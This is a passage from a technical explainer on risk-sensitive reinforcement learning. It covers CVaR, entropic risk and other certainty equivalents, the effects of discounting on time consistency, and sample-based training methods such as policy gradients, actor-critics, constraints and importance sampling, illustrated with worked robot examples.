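Each point of reward counts as one point while the target is unmet, and any surplus beyond the target counts for nothing. These counted rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one, so a policy that maximises their total also minimises the final shortfall. In the fault example with a remaining target of 40, the safe repair gives 20 and the gamble gives an average of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (−60) = 30. The difference of 10 equals the difference in average shortfalls.

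Chávez and Li apply the same cancellation to objectives other than CVaR. For an OCE, the reward at each step is u(r − b) − u(−b). This reward is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that no per-step reward can reproduce a concave utility, because the theorem concerns rewards that depend only on the original state and action.

With the new rewards, each round of updates shrinks errors from any bounded starting estimates. Muni and colleagues also show how to bound the best CVaR from above and below by running the calculation twice, rounding the running total down to the grid in one run and up in the other. The grid still has to be fine, because at a discount factor of 0.9 and τ = 10%, a spacing of 0.01 can lead to a loss of up to 0.9 points.

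In the experiment, a robot crosses a grid, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each crater it enters, and noise sometimes pushes it the wrong way. As τ falls, the robot takes a longer route and enters fewer craters. A version that learns from samples agrees closely with one that knows the transition probabilities, except when τ is around 50% to 60%, where the preferred route changes. The experiments store values in tables, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks. The method still removes the main objection to the older construction, and a designer who wants whole-return CVaR has little reason to keep the single reward at the end.

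*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines a similar running total, called stock, with estimates of the full return distribution. This approach also matters for discounted tasks.

### Carrying a risk level instead

The main rival method stores a risk level instead of a remaining target. It relies on the earlier decomposition of CVaR into CVaRs at other levels. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, a much narrower range than a running total can cover. Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned the decomposition into a planning algorithm in 2015, and other researchers adopted it widely, including for motion planning in automated vehicles.

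*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this algorithm can miss the best policy however finely it divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, an agent maximises CVaR at 50% and starts in one of two equally likely states. One state always pays 10. In the other, the agent can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. Taking the 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and gambling gives −14, but the algorithm calculates a best CVaR of 4.

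This happens because, as described earlier, the algorithm can pick a different action for each choice the adversary makes. In effect, it swaps a maximum over policies with a minimum over odds. The remaining-target method swaps two maxima, which never changes the value, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their result doesn't affect this method. A risk-level method also works for VaR, because the VaR decomposition maximises over levels instead of minimising.

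For EVaR, the published decomposition fails even at scoring a fixed policy. EVaR's adversary can change the outcome probabilities only within a limit on relative entropy. Hau and colleagues' corrected formula lets it use little relative entropy in branches where it can do no harm and more in others, as long as the average stays within the limit. The earlier formula makes it use the same total in every branch, which weakens the adversary and can make a policy look safer than it is. The corrected formula scores a fixed policy correctly but can't be used to find the best one. However, EVaR is a maximum over β of entropic scores, so a designer can find the best entropic policy for each β and keep the one with the highest EVaR. Without discounting, those policies don't need a running total of past reward.

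Godbout and Durand attribute the CVaR failure to requirements that can contradict one another. In the counterexample, each action leads to a risk level that favours the other action. If the agent takes the certain 0, that branch makes up the entire worst half of outcomes, so the risk level there is 100% and the gamble looks better because its mean is 40. If the agent gambles, only the loss of 50 from that branch falls in the worst half, so the risk level is 40% and the certain 0 looks better.

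To prove that one policy can't work for every starting level, they add a third action to this task. Agents that start at levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a stored risk level of 50%, yet each needs a different action there. A rule based only on the state and the stored level can't be right for all three.

If the algorithm solves for every starting target, its solution works for any CVaR level, because τ affects only the search over η and not which action minimises the average shortfall. Godbout and Durand are therefore too pessimistic about CVaR when they describe the running-total approach as limited to one starting level as well. In the fault example, a designer who wants CVaR at 2% can use the same table of choices. The score becomes η minus five times the average shortfall after a fault. This score is 20 at a target of 20 and −10 at a target of 40, so the robot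 starts with the lower target and repairs safely. Muni and colleagues obtained their policies for levels from 1% to 100% in this way, from a single run of each algorithm.

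## Discounting and long horizons

Without discounting, an agent that maximises entropic risk applies the same β throughout the episode, and Marthe and colleagues note that one policy is then optimal for every subproblem. A discount factor below 1 changes this. When β applies to the whole discounted return, exp(−βG) is a product with one factor, exp(−βγᵗrₜ), for each step t. Rewards already collected still cancel out, but the agent now weighs the rewards at step t with the coefficient

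βₜ = β·γᵗ

This shrinks towards zero, so the agent becomes less risk-averse as the episode goes on and approaches risk neutrality.

In this example, the agent again chooses between a sure 8 and the dock-edge lottery, which pays 10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. The choice ends the episode at step t, with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The table gives the value of the lottery in points received at that step.

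| Step of the choice | Coefficient βₜ | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | −14.7 | Sure 8 |
| 100 | 0.0183 | 6.57 | Sure 8 |
| 159 | 0.0101 | 8.001 | Gamble |
| 300 | 0.0025 | 8.74 | Gamble |

The agent is indifferent between the gamble and the alternative at a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.010124. Its coefficient falls from 0.010217 at step 158 to 0.010115 at step 159, so it refuses the gamble through step 158 and accepts it from step 159 on, even though the odds and payoffs are the same at every step. With γ = 0.9 the switch comes at step 16, and with γ = 0.999 it comes at step 1,597.

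### Keeping the clock running

An agent that plans to refuse the gamble before step 159 and accept it afterwards is time-consistent, because it maximises the entropic score of the discounted return from step 0 throughout. Its β stays constant when measured in step-0 points, although in current points it falls at exactly the rate at which discounting shrinks those points. The plan therefore doesn't conflict with Acciaio and Penner's result that a time-consistent entropic agent must keep β constant.

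The agent reverses its plan if it reaches the choice at step 200 and recalculates as if the episode had just begun. The coefficient is then 0.05 again, the gamble scores −14.7, and the agent takes the sure 8 instead of gambling as planned. This reset makes the agent more cautious here, but it may already have given up points to reach a gamble that it now rejects.

*Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives an example of a choice between two bills. Bill X costs $1,000 in one year with probability 0.3, and bill Y costs $2,000 in two years with probability 0.1. The yearly discount factor is 0.92 and the risk coefficient is 0.001 per dollar. Today, Y has the lower risk-adjusted cost, $367 against $373. Just before the first year ends, recalculating with the same coefficient and discounting from that date gives $425 for Y and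 $416 for X, so the decision maker switches to X without having learned anything new. If the coefficient were instead multiplied by the discount factor, giving 0.00092, Y would still be cheaper at $399 against $406.

Applying the utility to each reward separately and adding up the discounted results avoids the reversal, but Osogami shows that this method does not account for accumulated risk. Suppose one payment plan costs $1,000 today, while another has a 0.0475 probability of costing $1,000 a day for 20 days and otherwise costs nothing. A risk-averse person may well prefer to pay the sure $1,000 rather than risk losing $20,000. Yet any utility applied day by day favours the second plan, because its expected disutility is at most 20 × 0.0475 = 0.95 times that of the first.

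### Three ways to handle a long task

One way is to keep the objective and let the policy depend on time. Write V(s; β) for the best entropic score from state s when the coefficient is β. Then

V(s; β) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−βγ·V(s′; βγ)) }

The coefficient on the right is βγ, so each step needs its own set of values. Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel derived a recursion of this kind in 1987. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent can ignore its earlier states and rewards but may need a different rule at each step. *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) uses time-dependent risk levels in the same way to plan for both entropic risk and EVaR.

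Another way is the recursive objective with a constant β:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (γ/β) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−βV(s′)) }

Evan Porteus studied this version in 1975. As with any recursive OCE, the best policy is stationary, so resetting the clock does not change the agent's choices. With β = 0.05, the agent refuses the gamble at every step. But the score is no longer the entropic risk of the discounted return.

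The third way is to drop discounting. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) proves that some stationary policy is optimal for the entropic risk of the total reward, and likewise for its EVaR, provided the MDP eventually ends under every policy. The agent's β stays the same throughout, and its score is based on an actual total that an owner can look up.

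The differences show up in a choice at step 200 between the gamble and the sure 8, as valued from step 0.

| Objective | What the policy depends on | Gamble | Sure 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk of the discounted return | State and time | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Recursive entropic risk, constant β | State | −1.97 | 1.07 |
| Entropic risk of the undiscounted total | State | −14.7 | 8 |

Designers often justify discounting as a stand-in for the chance that an episode ends. This works for a risk-neutral agent, because a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of stopping after each step give the same average return. A risk-averse agent values the two differently. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step. With discounting, its return is a certain 100. With random stopping, its total averages 100 but varies widely, and at β = 0.05 its entropic value is only 36.3. A designer who expects random endings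 should therefore model them directly.

Without discounting, a penalty on each step can make the entropic score minus infinity. If a robot loses 1 point per step and has a 1% chance of finishing after each one, this happens for any β above about 0.01 because the tail of its losses is too heavy. If every available policy has this problem, the designer has to lower β or cap the length of the episode.

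### Learning with a constant coefficient

The constant-β recursion is attractive for learning because it needs only one table of values. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, use it as a surrogate for the entropic risk of the discounted return. They show that its best stationary policy minimises an upper bound on the average exponential loss, E[exp(−βG)], over all stationary policies. A policy's recursive score never exceeds its whole-return score with coefficient β/γ, because the recursion keeps applying β at later steps, where the whole-return objective would apply a smaller coefficient.

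Maximising the surrogate therefore raises a lower bound on the whole-return score. A proof in the May 2026 version equates the two scores, which can't be right in general because the same gamble in the table above scores 1.12 on one and −1.97 on the other. The follow-up by Naskar and colleagues, which shares three authors with that paper, describes the relation correctly and notes that the two objectives can rank stationary policies differently.

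The follow-up also reports a bound on the gap when rewards are never negative and every stationary policy is certain to reach an end state. The best values of the average exponential loss then differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected length of an episode. If episodes average at most ten steps and γ = 0.99, the gap is at most 0.1. Since the average loss here lies between 0 and 1, this may be reassuring if the best achievable loss is 0.8, but much less so if it is 0.05. The bound is useless when episodes are long.

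Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms for learning the surrogate from experience. The recursion takes the logarithm of an average, so replacing the average with a single sample gives a biased estimate. Their two-timescale algorithm keeps a quickly updated estimate of the average and uses its logarithm to adjust the values more slowly. Their one-timescale algorithm avoids the logarithm by learning exp(−βV/γ) directly, since one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of its update. They prove that both algorithms converge to the surrogate's solution.

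Naskar and colleagues add convergence rates for an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience. In both cases the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n updates, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes roughly four times as many updates. The simpler algorithm reaches this rate without knowledge of the environment if it averages its estimates over time and each state has a single best action.

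A gridworld experiment also tests whether the surrogate produces cautious behaviour. An agent crosses a 4 × 12 grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 30 for a fall. It slips with probability 0.02 in the row nearest the cliff and never in the top row. A risk-neutral learner takes the short route along the cliff. The one-timescale algorithm does much the same at a coefficient of 0.0001, while at 10 both algorithms prefer routes farther away. The experiment confirms that a larger coefficient produces more caution, but testing two values 100,000 times apart gives little guidance on choosing one. It also lacks a comparison with a policy computed for the whole-return objective, and the bound on the gap doesn't apply because the rewards are negative.

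The convergence guarantee is also very weak at the larger coefficient. For the one-timescale algorithm, the constant in front of 1/√n contains the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimate that the analysis allows. In the cliff walk at a coefficient of 10, this ratio is about e^6667. A better analysis could presumably reduce it, but the guarantee would still be subject to the exponential lower bound for recursive entropic risk in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025).

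### Other utilities and other discount curves

For OCEs other than entropic risk, the agent needs to track both the time step and its accumulated reward. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, show how to plan for any OCE with any discount weights that start at 1 and never rise. With ordinary discounting by a factor γ, receiving reward r changes the remaining target from b to b′ = (b − r)/γ. Dividing by γ restates the target in points earned at the next step, which are worth less. At γ = 0.99, a robot that is 10 points short of its target and earns nothing for 100 steps will then need 27.3 points to reach it.

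The best-known alternative to ordinary discounting is hyperbolic discounting, with weights 1/(1 + kt). At k = 1, waiting one step halves a reward's value at the start but reduces it by only an eleventh at step 9. An agent may therefore prefer $1 now to $1.10 at the next step, yet prefer the $1.10 if both payments are delayed by a year. If it recalculates from scratch at every step, it will switch to the $1 once that payment is available, even if nothing is uncertain. Moghimi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the objective at the start and letting the policy depend on time.

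Their grid-world example shows how the discount curve interacts with risk aversion. An agent moves up or right to one of six cells on the diagonal, each of which ends the episode. Farther cells take longer to reach, and five of the six pay one of two equally likely amounts. Each combination of objective and discounting leads to a different cell:

| Objective | Ordinary discounting, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
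|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer cell and both risk-averse agents a farther one. Compared with ordinary discounting, it penalises the first few steps of delay more and later steps less. The risk-neutral agent chooses among nearby gambles, where the heavier early penalty matters. The risk-averse agents have ruled those gambles out, so the lighter later penalty matters more to them. Changing only the discount curve can therefore change which risks an agent takes.

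Strong risk aversion can also outweigh the effect of discounting. In a simulated 30-period investment problem, an agent could pay for a goal halfway through or save for a later one worth twice as much. A risk-neutral agent chose the early goal in 28% of episodes with ordinary discounting and 44% with hyperbolic discounting. An agent that maximised CVaR at 10% chose it in 89% without discounting and 84% with hyperbolic discounting, a difference well within the variation between runs.

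Moghimi and colleagues also trained agents on 50 Atari video games with hyperbolic discounting. The baseline, a 2019 method by William Fedus and colleagues, combines values learned at ten ordinary discount factors in fixed proportions, which in effect treats every step as the first. The time-consistent version shifts the proportions as the episode proceeds. It scored higher in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18%.

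Some of that gain came from giving the agent the time as an input. Compared with a baseline that also had the time but kept the fixed proportions, the new version did better on 33 games, with a median improvement of 8%. This is decent evidence that resetting the clock can hurt performance, though each result comes from only three runs per game. All the Atari agents were risk-neutral, so this isn't evidence about tail aversion.

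### When the worst failures come late

Moghimi and colleagues prove that risk aversion fades over the episode for any smooth, strictly increasing utility, not only the exponential, provided rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. Late in the episode, the agent's choices can move the total discounted return only within a narrow range. A smooth utility curve is almost a straight line over that range, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral. Plain hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so the result covers them only after some modification, such as a switch to ordinary discounting at a late step.

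For entropic risk, they also bound what an agent loses by following its risk-averse plan up to step T and a risk-neutral policy from then on. The loss is at most

β·Δ²·D²/8

where Δ is the range of possible rewards in one step and D is the sum of the discount weights from step T on. The bound follows from a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma), by which the entropic score of a bounded return is below its mean by at most β/8 times the square of its range. With β = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −100 and 10, the loss is below 1 point if the switch comes at step 674 or later. Moghimi and colleagues intend this as a theoretical tool and don't recommend the switch as a practical algorithm.

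The bound is small largely because discounting gives late harm almost no weight. A 100-point fall at step 674 lowers the discounted return by only 0.11 points. A small loss in discounted return therefore doesn't mean the switch is safe.

CVaR behaves differently because its utility is flat above the target. Once no remaining outcome can bring the agent below its target, it is indifferent between all its options. Suppose the agent is 10 points ahead of its target, discounted to step 0, and γ = 0.99. From step 230 on, a single 100-point loss subtracts less than 10 points after the same discounting. If that is the most the agent can still lose, it has no reason to avoid the loss, even when it could do so without giving up any reward. Moghimi and colleagues recommend mixing CVaR with a small weight on the mean, which gives the agent a reason to prefer better outcomes. This also helps training,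 since the algorithm can't learn which action to prefer when all of them have the same value. But the agent is then risk-neutral about late losses, so it will still accept a late gamble with a good average.

If an agent's worst failures come late, as with a robot whose battery may catch fire after hours of use, its risk aversion will have faded by the time it is most needed. This problem could easily go unnoticed in short trials. A robot with β = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 would refuse the dock-edge gamble in every 100-step trial but accept it from step 159 on in a longer deployment. A check for reversals would not reveal the problem, because the robot would be following its original plan exactly.

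Raising β is a poor remedy. The designer would need a starting β of about 1.54 to make the agent refuse the gamble up to about step 500. At step 0, that agent would treat a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 points as a certain loss of 91. Raising γ delays the fading without this side effect, but Moghimi and colleagues warn that values close to 1 can make training slow and unstable.

The right choice depends on why the designer discounts. In finance, a discount weight can be the price today of a dollar paid later. A trader who cares about present value should worry less about a distant loss, so the time-dependent policy is correct. But an injury at step 500 is as bad as one at step 0, and many designers discount mainly to stabilise training. In those cases, the undiscounted total is the better objective for tasks that are sure to end, if β is small enough to keep the score finite. For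 tasks with no natural end, the constant-β recursion at least keeps the agent as averse to a gamble at step 500 as at step 0, although discounting still makes it trade distant harm for smaller benefits now.

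## Estimating and training the objective from samples

An agent without an exact model of its task has to estimate its objective from sampled episodes. This is harder for a tail-averse agent than for a risk-neutral one, because a tail-averse objective depends most on the rarest episodes.

### Gradients for entropic risk and other OCEs

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters, here called θ. Write Z for the sum of ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) over an episode, which is the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so for any function f of the return, the gradient of E[f(G)] is E[f(G)·Z]. For entropic risk this gives

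∇ρ_β = −(1/β) E[w·Z], where w = exp(−βG) / E[exp(−βG)]

Each episode has a weight w proportional to exp(−βG), and the minus sign in the gradient moves the policy away from heavily weighted episodes. Since Z averages to zero, subtracting a constant baseline from the weights leaves the gradient unchanged, so the gradient also equals E[((1 − w)/β)·Z].

On the dock edge at β = 0.05, w is 71.2 for a fall and 0.29 for an ordinary delivery. A fall therefore multiplies Z by −1,404 and a delivery multiplies it by 14.2. For a risk-neutral agent with the mean as its baseline, the multipliers are −108.9 and 1.1. Falls make up 1% of episodes but carry 71% of the weight, which is also the chance of a fall under the adversary's odds.

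For a general OCE, the agent maximises J = η + E[u(G − η)] over the policy and η together. The two gradients are

∂J/∂η = 1 − E[u′(G − η)]

∇J = E[u(G − η)·Z]

The best η makes the average slope of u equal to 1. For CVaR, a fraction τ of returns then lies below η, and for entropic risk, exp(−β(G − η)) averages 1. At that η, the second formula is the gradient of the OCE itself, because a small change in η has no first-order effect on the score.

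A basic training loop has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record G and Z for each.
2. Move η a small distance in the direction of 1 minus the batch average of u′(G − η).
3. Calculate u(G − η) for each episode and subtract a baseline.
4. Multiply each result by that episode's Z, average over the batch, and move θ a small distance in that direction.
5. Repeat, and regularly score the policy on fresh episodes that play no part in training.

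For objectives other than entropic risk, the policy also needs the remaining target as an input. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (2025) trains a policy that takes a variable like η as an input, then searches for the variable's best value by stochastic gradient descent. Either method can stop at a poor η when the score has plateaus, as in the fault example, so starting from several values is worthwhile.

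### Batches without a failure

A batch of training episodes can miss falls, as the 100 recorded crossings did earlier. The table shows how this affects the estimated entropic value at β = 0.05 when the robot always takes the edge. The true value is −14.7.

| Falls in 100 episodes | Share of batches | Estimated entropic value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 37% | −14.7 |
| 2 | 18% | −25.4 |
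| 3 or more | 8% | −32.4 or lower |

The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Suppose the robot takes the edge in half of its episodes and the aisles in the rest. About 61% of batches then contain no fall, and these make the robot more likely to take the edge, because 10 is better than 8. Once the robot takes the edge in only a tenth of its episodes, 90% of batches contain no fall and push the policy back toward the edge. The occasional batch with a fall moves the policy much further in the other direction, so the updates are right on average. But any safeguard that limits the size of an update can bias them toward the edge.

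A better estimator can't remove the exponential growth, described earlier, in the number of samples needed. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) calls this growth the "intrinsic statistical price" of entropic risk.

### The logarithm of a sample mean

The estimates in the table average about −9.1, which is 5.5 points too high. The batch average of exp(−βG) is unbiased, but the score uses its logarithm. A logarithm curves downwards, so the average of the logarithms is below the logarithm of the average. Multiplying by −1/β reverses the direction of this error, so the bias is always optimistic. With 1,000 episodes per batch, it falls to about half a point.

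In the extreme case, a batch of one, the agent puts a single sampled next state into the recursive entropic equation. The logarithm then undoes the exponential and leaves r + γV(s′), the ordinary risk-neutral update. In an example from Thoppe and colleagues, an agent can either wait and earn nothing, or earn 1 point and run a 1% risk of entering a state where it loses 10 points per step forever. With γ = 0.9 and a risk coefficient of 0.1, the recursive value is −47.6 for the risky action and 0 for waiting. The risk-neutral values are 0.92 for the risky action and 0.83 for waiting, so an agent that updates from single samples learns to take the risk. Their remedy, described earlier, is to track the inner average separately.

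Large exponentials also cause numerical errors. Single-precision arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, overflows at about exp(88.7). At β = 0.05, a return below about −1,774 is enough. The standard remedy is to subtract the lowest return in the batch, G_min, before taking exponentials:

ρ_β ≈ G_min − (1/β) ln( average of exp(−β(G − G_min)) )

No exponent is now above zero, so nothing overflows. The estimate is still biased, and a batch without falls still gives 10.

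### Episodes that CVaR discards

The usual policy gradient for CVaR uses only the worst fraction τ of episodes, so at τ = 5% a batch of 100 yields five useful ones. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) adds that the gradient can vanish when τ is small. For example, an untrained agent in a maze may nearly always fail in the same way. Its worst episodes then all have the same return, so none falls below the τ-quantile of returns and the estimated gradient is zero.

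Discarding the best episodes may also prevent the agent from ever learning from its successes, a problem that *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls "blindness to success". To avoid this, the paper starts training at a level of 100%, which is risk-neutral, and gradually lowers the level to τ.

*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap with the cap. The paper proves that this doesn't change the problem if the cap is correct. The OCE formula suggests why. With a cap of η, the average capped return equals η minus the average shortfall, so maximising the average capped return minimises the average shortfall. Episodes that reach the cap now count as successes. But the correct cap depends on the best policy, which the agent doesn't know at the start, and capping doesn't help if the batch contains no failures.

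### The exponential actor-critic

Actor-critic methods train two neural networks: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. The actor can then learn from individual steps instead of whole episodes. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) adapts this approach to entropic risk with a method called rsEAC. Its actor always picks a single action in each state and adjusts that action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. This keeps the exponential out of the actor's update, but the critic still has to learn an average of exponentials.

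They first show that estimating that average directly with a network can cause numerical problems. In CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task, a perfect controller has a discounted return of about 99 at γ = 0.99. With β = 1, the network would have to learn exp(−99), or about 10⁻⁴³. The values and gradients were nearly zero for risk-averse settings and enormous for risk-seeking ones. Only one of the four coefficients tested led to an optimal policy.

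In rsEAC, the network instead outputs x, the logarithm of the average. If y is the logarithm of the target for an update, the gradient contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). Granados and Pacheco rewrite this as exp(x + max(x, y)) times a number between −1 and 1, so only the exponential can become extreme. For a risk-averse agent, they then subtract the lowest exponent in the minibatch (the random sample of stored transitions used for each update) and cap the result at 5. With these changes, all four coefficients led to optimal policies in CartPole.

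The main tests use three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earn reward for speed in either direction. On one side of the starting point, each step adds zero-mean random noise to the reward, with a standard deviation of 10 (7 for Ant), so a risk-averse robot should go the other way. The tests compare rsEAC with an earlier entropic actor-critic, R-AC, and with two methods that penalise other measures of spread, MVPI and mean Gini deviation. Each algorithm had ten runs of a million steps. The candidate values of β for rsEAC were 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05, with the sign reversed so that positive means risk-averse.

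The rsEAC robots spent little time in the noisy regions and earned more reward than R-AC's in all three tasks. They did about as well as MVPI's overall, and better in Ant. This is good evidence that the stabilised updates work, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because the noise appears on every step in the region and the agent gets plenty of examples of it. The robot also loses no reward on average by avoiding the noise, since the noise averages zero and speed earns the same reward in both directions.

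The cap on the exponent may also cause the critic to underweight the rarest failures. Suppose an action returns 10 with probability 0.999 and −200 with probability 0.001, and β = 0.05. Its entropic value is −62.4. If every transition in the minibatch comes from this action, a failure should have more than 900 times the exponential factor of a success, but the cap limits the ratio to e⁵, or about 148. The capped updates then balance at a value of 6.8. A team using this method for rare failures should raise the cap until the critic's values stop changing, though this brings back some of the instability. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their changes may not stabilise training in every setting and that β needs tuning for each task.

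### Training with OCE constraints

A designer can also maximise average reward subject to a limit on risk. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* does this for quantities such as a robot's speed v, whose CVaR over the worst (here, fastest) fraction τ of steps must stay below a limit c. At each step, the agent receives the modified reward

r − λ·(t + (v − t)⁺/τ − c)

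where t plays the role of η, and λ is a price that rises while the robot exceeds the limit. An ordinary algorithm trains the policy on this reward, a gradient step adjusts λ and t, and the cycle repeats.

This method applies the risk measure to the pool of all individual steps, so its objective is neither whole-return nor recursive. If a robot falls once in every 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, then one step in 100,000 is a fall. Falls make up only 0.1% of the worst 1% of steps, but episodes with a fall make up all of the worst 1% of episodes. The method therefore suits risks that build up over many steps, such as speeding, better than single accidents.

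The paper proves convergence to an approximately stationary point, where small changes to λ and t bring no further improvement. Halving the tolerance can take up to 256 times as many cycles, and each cycle requires a nearly optimal policy for the current λ and t.

The experiments include four navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with random noise in the agent's actions. The baseline is PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, trained without constraints. Cost is the number of steps on which the agent broke a rule. All figures are averages over the last ten episodes.

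| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agents broke no rules in these episodes, but the one in Button lost 89% of its reward. An agent that breaks a rule in one episode in a hundred would still have a 90% chance of breaking none in ten. Since the PPO agents had no constraint, the comparison also doesn't show whether a CVaR constraint works better than an ordinary limit on average cost.

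### Learning from a fixed dataset

When experiments are dangerous or expensive, an agent may have to learn entirely from past recordings. Hanzhen Wang and colleagues handle the missing information with pessimism. Their algorithm estimates transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies and then subtracts a penalty from the value of each action. For whole-return OCEs, the penalty is

2·H·L·√(2 ln(S·A·H·K/δ) / N)

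where H is the number of steps, L is the steepest slope of u, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of recorded episodes, δ is the allowed chance of error, and N is how often the recordings contain that action in that state at that step. An action with few recordings gets a low value even if every recording of it ended well. This protects the agent from a dataset that happens to contain no falls.

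The loss compared with the best policy is at most of order H²·L·√(C*·S/K), ignoring logarithmic factors and the small error from using a grid of remaining targets. C* measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. If the best policy always takes the aisles but the recorded robots did so in only 2% of runs, C* is at least 50, and the bound requires at least 50 times as many episodes as it would with perfect coverage. The dependence on C*, S and K matches the paper's lower bound. A similar guarantee holds for recursive OCEs, and the paper extends both to large state spaces where transitions and rewards are linear in known features.

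The work is purely theoretical, and its penalties seem far too large to use as they stand. For example, with CVaR at 5%, δ = 5%, and 10 million recorded episodes of a task with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, an action needs nearly 8 million recordings before its penalty drops to a tenth of the largest possible return. A team would have to scale the penalty down by trial and error, which would give up the guarantee.

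### Making failures more common in training

Importance sampling draws rare events more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. If a simulator makes the robot fall on 50% of its crossings instead of 1%, each fall gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each safe crossing a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. At β = 0.05, the weighted average of exp(−βG) still has the correct expected value of 2.085. With 100 episodes, its standard error drops from 1.47 to 0.088. Without importance sampling, reaching that error would take about 277 times as many episodes. The ideal fall rate is 71%, the adversary's chance of a fall, because every weighted episode then contributes exactly 2.085 and the sampling error disappears.

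These weights depend on the true probability of a fall. If it is 3% and the designer enters 1%, the method gives a precise estimate of −14.7 when the true value is −32.4. In long episodes the weights also multiply, so a few episodes can dominate the average. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* uses the cross-entropy method to choose automatically what to oversample. The method repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the conditions that produced the worst results. This approach requires control over those conditions, and it can't find kinds of failure that the simulator doesn't include.

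A simpler approach is to stage failures, for example by making the robot slip on a tenth of its crossings, and train on the results without reweighting them. The agent then learns behaviour suited to the staged failure rate instead of the true one. At β = 0.01 and the true 1% fall rate, the edge is worth 8.02 and the robot should narrowly prefer it to the aisles. At a 10% rate the edge is worth −8.3, so the robot avoids it. Staging failures also requires an estimate of the harm, and entropic risk magnifies errors in that estimate. If a fall really returns −140 instead of −100, the value of the edge at β = 0.05 is −49.0 instead of −14.7.

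In model-based training, the agent learns a model of its environment and practises in it. This can easily produce millions of episodes, but they contain no information beyond what is in the model. If the model comes from 100 crossings without a fall, the robot never falls in the simulated episodes either. A designer can prevent this by adding imaginary observations to the data. Adding one fall and one safe crossing brings the estimated fall rate to 1 in 102 and the value of the edge to −14.4. Adding half an observation of each brings the value to −5.8. The value therefore depends heavily on how many imaginary observations the designer adds. That number can't be determined from the data, so the designer should report results for several choices.

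Importance sampling seems the best default when engineers have a simulator and can justify their failure probabilities, because it keeps the original objective. If they can't justify a probability, training on a range of plausible values is more honest than choosing one.

### Signs of a failing run

One common sign of failed training is an agent that does almost nothing. This may also be the correct response to a large β, so the team should score a few simple hand-written policies on the same objective. If standing still scores 0 and a scripted trip through the aisles scores 8, an agent that stands still has failed to learn. If no scripted policy beats standing still, the objective may be too cautious. Numerical problems can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. In a grid-world test by Granados and Pacheco, the estimated values exploded at a risk-averse coefficient of 10, and the agent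 couldn't reach its destination.

Sudden jumps in the loss when a rare failure appears are another warning. At β = 0.05, the first fall in a batch of 100 moves the estimate from 10 to −14.7. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is a useful check. With one fall among 100 crossings it is about 2, so the update is about as noisy as an average of two equally weighted episodes. Larger batches or importance sampling can help. Clipping the loss smooths the curve, but may do so by removing the failure's influence. A smooth curve also isn't reassuring if the training data contain no failures.

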